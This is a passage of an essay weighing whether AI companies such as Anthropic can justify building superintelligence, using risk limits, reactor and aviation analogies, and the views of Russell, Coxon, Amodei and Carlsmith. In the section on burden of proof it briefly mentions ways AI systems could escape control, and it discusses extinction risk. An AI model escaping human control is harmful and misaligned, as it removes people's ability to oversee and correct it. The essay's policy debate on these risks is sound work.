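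In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, Russell says companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." That goes somewhat beyond the findings, because a company that reserves the right to continue when its rivals do hasn't necessarily decided to release an unsafe system. But it has given up a promise that would have stopped it, so outsiders have less reason to rely on its restraint.

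### Coxon and Amodei

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated them at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. In the posts, he explains why he thinks people who fear AI still build it. He writes that many at OpenAI haven't really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic understand it well, he writes, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly and conclude that they must get to superintelligence first. Coxon considers this an arrogant gamble for a private company and thinks anyone who takes it should have to be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists.

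Amodei told CNN that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising an industry that moves too fast, NDTV Profit reports. But Coxon's own post, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, accuses both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly.

A developer can be the most careful in the industry and still not be acceptably safe, because the first description is relative and the second is absolute. If Anthropic is the most careful developer, that is a reason to prefer it to its rivals, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should be doing what Anthropic does.

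Amodei's defence is that the wrong people would control AI if careful developers went too slowly. This is mainly a claim about net risk, and he doesn't say that the risk from Anthropic's own activity is below any fixed limit. His plan to slow the whole industry together includes outside evaluators at each company, common safety standards with limits on the pace of development, and eventually international cooperation. According to International Business Times, he also told CNN that he is uneasy about a few private companies controlling a technology that "belongs to all of us", which is close to conceding that his company shouldn't be making these decisions by itself.

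### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Few people have accepted the case against AI developers as fully as Joe Carlsmith and then gone to work for one. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In late 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits.

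He believes that even his new employer, Anthropic, has a serious chance of causing human extinction or helping to cause it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He spent much of 2025 working out the most promising plan he could find for controlling superintelligence. He summarizes the plan as getting lucky or having weaker AI systems solve the problem, and working through the details made him more pessimistic.

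He also thinks medical and economic gains don't justify building superintelligence with present knowledge, because waiting a few years would make those gains safer to pursue. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who is entirely selfish. He thinks the only justification that could work is that somebody else would build it anyway.

Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably makes the world safer, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. A leading developer can share safety research on the most capable models, show the public how those models misbehave, set better norms and argue for regulation with unusual authority. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. A fair comparison would have to consider what Anthropic's staff would do if the company didn't exist, and some of them might do equally useful safety work at a university or in government. He is also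 wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would cripple the business.

In the example's terms, Carlsmith thinks Anthropic fails the limit test and probably passes the net-risk test. One reader of his post called it a full justification for not working at Anthropic. It does contain one if the limit test is the only test that matters to someone choosing a job, but Carlsmith doesn't think it is.

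### "Someone else would build it anyway"

The rivals plea, as we might call this justification, has several premises, and a developer needs all of them.

The premise that rivals are close behind is fairly strong. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A single American company that stopped would probably delay the frontier by less, since its American rivals would continue.

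The argument also requires the rivals to be more dangerous. Anthropic can make it much more easily about xAI or DeepSeek than about OpenAI, which got the same D+ for existential safety. Any company can make the argument, including those that are not the most careful. Musk's company xAI got an F from the reviewers, yet according to MIRI's researchers, he has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

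The plea is weakest in requiring that the company's participation not make its rivals much more dangerous. In the example, the company lowers the total risk by one percentage point. If competition with it led the rivals to cut corners, and their chance of causing extinction rose from 25 percent to 26.25 percent, that benefit would disappear (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 26.25% = 25%). Any further increase would make the company's presence harmful. Nobody can estimate the effect of competition precisely enough to rule out a rise that small.

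The company must also stay careful when care becomes expensive. Russell doubts any chief executive could do this. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would all like to stop. But according to Bove, he also thinks that if one company stopped alone, rivals would overtake it and its investors would remove the person responsible. Anthropic has some protection against such pressure from investors, because a trust with no financial stake was due to choose most of its board. A reader of Carlsmith's post replies that a large enough majority of shareholders could change that arrangement and then dismiss Amodei.

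Finally, the company must not be neglecting a better option. Coxon thinks there is one. He is optimistic about agreements between American companies to control the pace of development, and believes the attack on Hugging Face made them more feasible. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thinks might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

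We could describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all held back but each is tempted to continue. On some theories of rational choice, a company should then act as it wants all the others to act, and stop. Carlsmith answers that some competitors have said they will continue regardless, so they wouldn't match one company's restraint. This is a good reply to the demand that Anthropic close, but it gives the company no reason to resist laws that would stop its competitors too.

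### A reactor operator and an emergency

A nuclear operator might tell the regulator that its reactor has a 1 in 100 chance of core damage each year, a hundred times the American benchmark, but ask for a licence anyway, arguing that otherwise a less careful company will build a reactor twice as dangerous. The regulator would refuse both companies. Because it has the power to stop the rival, the operator can't justify its own reactor by saying that the rival's would be worse.

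AI developers can reply that no such regulator has authority over both California and China, but that defence would be weak even for a reactor near a border. Building a mediocre reactor 20 kilometres from a badly run foreign one doesn't make the foreign one safer, and it exposes residents to a second danger. The same is true of an AI company unless it displaces a worse competitor. The example assumed that it would, because the first company to build superintelligence settled the outcome for everyone. If several companies build it within a few months of each other, the first to finish, however careful, may add its own risk to the risk from the rest.

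Developers might prefer to compare themselves with people who act in an emergency. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire, and doctors may give an untested drug to a dying patient. We accept dangers from them that we would not tolerate outside an emergency. The British scheme also makes some allowance for exceptional reasons and for war.

This is a fairer parallel than the reactor in one respect, because it includes the danger posed by others. But an AI company helps cause the emergency it claims to be responding to, whereas firefighters don't usually start the main fire. Many legal systems limit the defence of necessity for people who helped create the danger. In the other cases, somebody else also gives permission. A fire service has public authority, the dying patient or the family consents, and a government decides when a country is at war. No public body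 has decided that AI developers may exceed the limits that apply to other industries.

Emergency powers should also end with the emergency. The Manhattan Project's scientists initially justified their work by the fear that Germany would build the bomb first, but the project continued after Germany surrendered. An AI company that justifies its work by pointing to rivals should say in advance what would make it stop, and should work hard to make that justification unnecessary.

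The companies have made some progress on the second of these. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause. But their proposals would take effect only if companies in several countries stopped at once on verifiable terms, and the companies didn't define what would trigger or end a pause. Krueger welcomed the gestures but complained that the executives still weren't telling people how urgent the danger was. Amodei has since gone further in a sequel to the September essay, which, according to Mowshowitz, sets out five things that AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has already taken on its own.

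### Who has to prove what

In a licensed industry such as aviation, a manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft is safe before it can be approved. If nobody knows how likely a crash is, the aircraft isn't approved, and showing that critics' crash estimates are poor doesn't change that. By this standard, discrediting the AI leaders' numbers wouldn't clear their companies, though many critics of those numbers argue as if it would.

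Only weak evidence supports the claim that the risk is around 10 percent. It is much easier to defend the separate claim that nobody has shown the risk to be below 1 in 10,000 a year, because no developer has published an argument that even tries to show this for superintelligence. Russell relies on both claims. In a December 2025 statement reproduced by Cumming, he accused the chief executives of admitting to risks as high as one in three that "they can neither justify nor improve".

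A sceptic has to be very confident for their estimate of the risk to fall below the limit. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the danger of extinction is imaginary, but thinks that if it is real, the chance of extinction within ten years is 5 percent. Their overall estimate is 0.5 percent, five times what the British limit allows over a decade. They would have to be 98 percent sure for their estimate to come down to the limit.

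An obvious objection to making developers prove their systems safe is that nobody can prove a negative. If every business had to prove that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe, all activity would stop, so putting the burden of proof on AI companies requires a specific reason. There are at least two. People who build the systems describe specific ways in which they could escape control, and the companies already test their models for the abilities involved. Someone who finds these scenarios fanciful will think the burden should stay with the critics. But it is awkward for a company to take that view in public while its own policy requires special safeguards against the danger.

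What the company has to prove also matters, because a burden of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Anthropic might be able to show that Claude Opus 5.5 is very unlikely to kill everyone, because the model has limited abilities that people can test. It can't yet show the same for a superintelligence. We could then call a developer's current product acceptably safe but deny that its plan to build superintelligence is acceptably safe. Carlsmith and Coxon mostly criticize the plan.

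Amodei has accepted part of the comparison with licensed industries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared advanced models with aeroplanes and argued that the law should require technical tests and audits, and let the government block or reverse a release that doesn't meet high standards. Much would depend on how the law treated inconclusive results. If the government could block a model only after finding a danger, it would still bear the burden of proof. Under a licensing system like the one for aircraft, an inconclusive result would be enough to keep the model off the market.

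### What a regulator, an employee and a supporter should do

Someone who concludes that no developer is acceptably safe still has to decide what to do, and the right choice depends on what they can change.

A regulator can restrict all the companies in its territory, so a company's plea that its rivals would carry on without it has little force there. Russell considers it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies take this gamble with everyone's lives. But applying the limit test to one company at a time could raise the total risk. In the example, closing only the careful company would raise it from 24 to 25 percent. The regulator should restrict all the companies together, or start with the most dangerous.

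Foreign developers are harder to regulate. MIRI's researchers propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit the largest training runs (more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations) and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The researchers concede that this would sacrifice some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. A government that finds their plan too drastic could still require its own developers to prove more than they do now, but it would have to consider whether foreign companies would take their place.

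An employee has much less power, and the important question for an individual is what their own work adds. Carlsmith starts by assuming that employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. He thinks safety researchers can be exceptions. This may explain why he and Coxon made opposite choices despite agreeing about so much. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, while Carlsmith went to work on how a model should behave. Evan Hubinger, who also works on safety, didn't resign, although *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he agreed with Coxon.

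Resigning can do some good even when it doesn't slow the company down. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his departure alone wouldn't stop the race and presented it as one more warning from an insider. He also urged researchers at the labs to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it will happen anyway. That excuse is a smaller version of a company's argument that its rivals will go ahead regardless, and it has the same weakness, because every member of a team can use it.

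People who stay have to protect their judgment. Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish his views on AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his work there, and would regard losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to quit. A LessWrong commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares in the company at all, since someone who might have to call a model unsafe shouldn't lose a fortune by doing so. The commenter has a point, and a salary without shares would be a simple remedy. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

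Supporters include customers, donors and, since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, ordinary shareholders. They can reasonably prefer the most careful company to its rivals. But their money also helps it build more powerful models, so their preference does more good when they switch from a worse developer than when they add to the industry's total income. They can say that Anthropic is safer than xAI without calling it safe, and they can back laws that would bind it along with everyone else. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supports efforts to stop anyone building superintelligence until people understand far better how to control it. He also thinks the company may one day have to leave the race even if its rivals don't.
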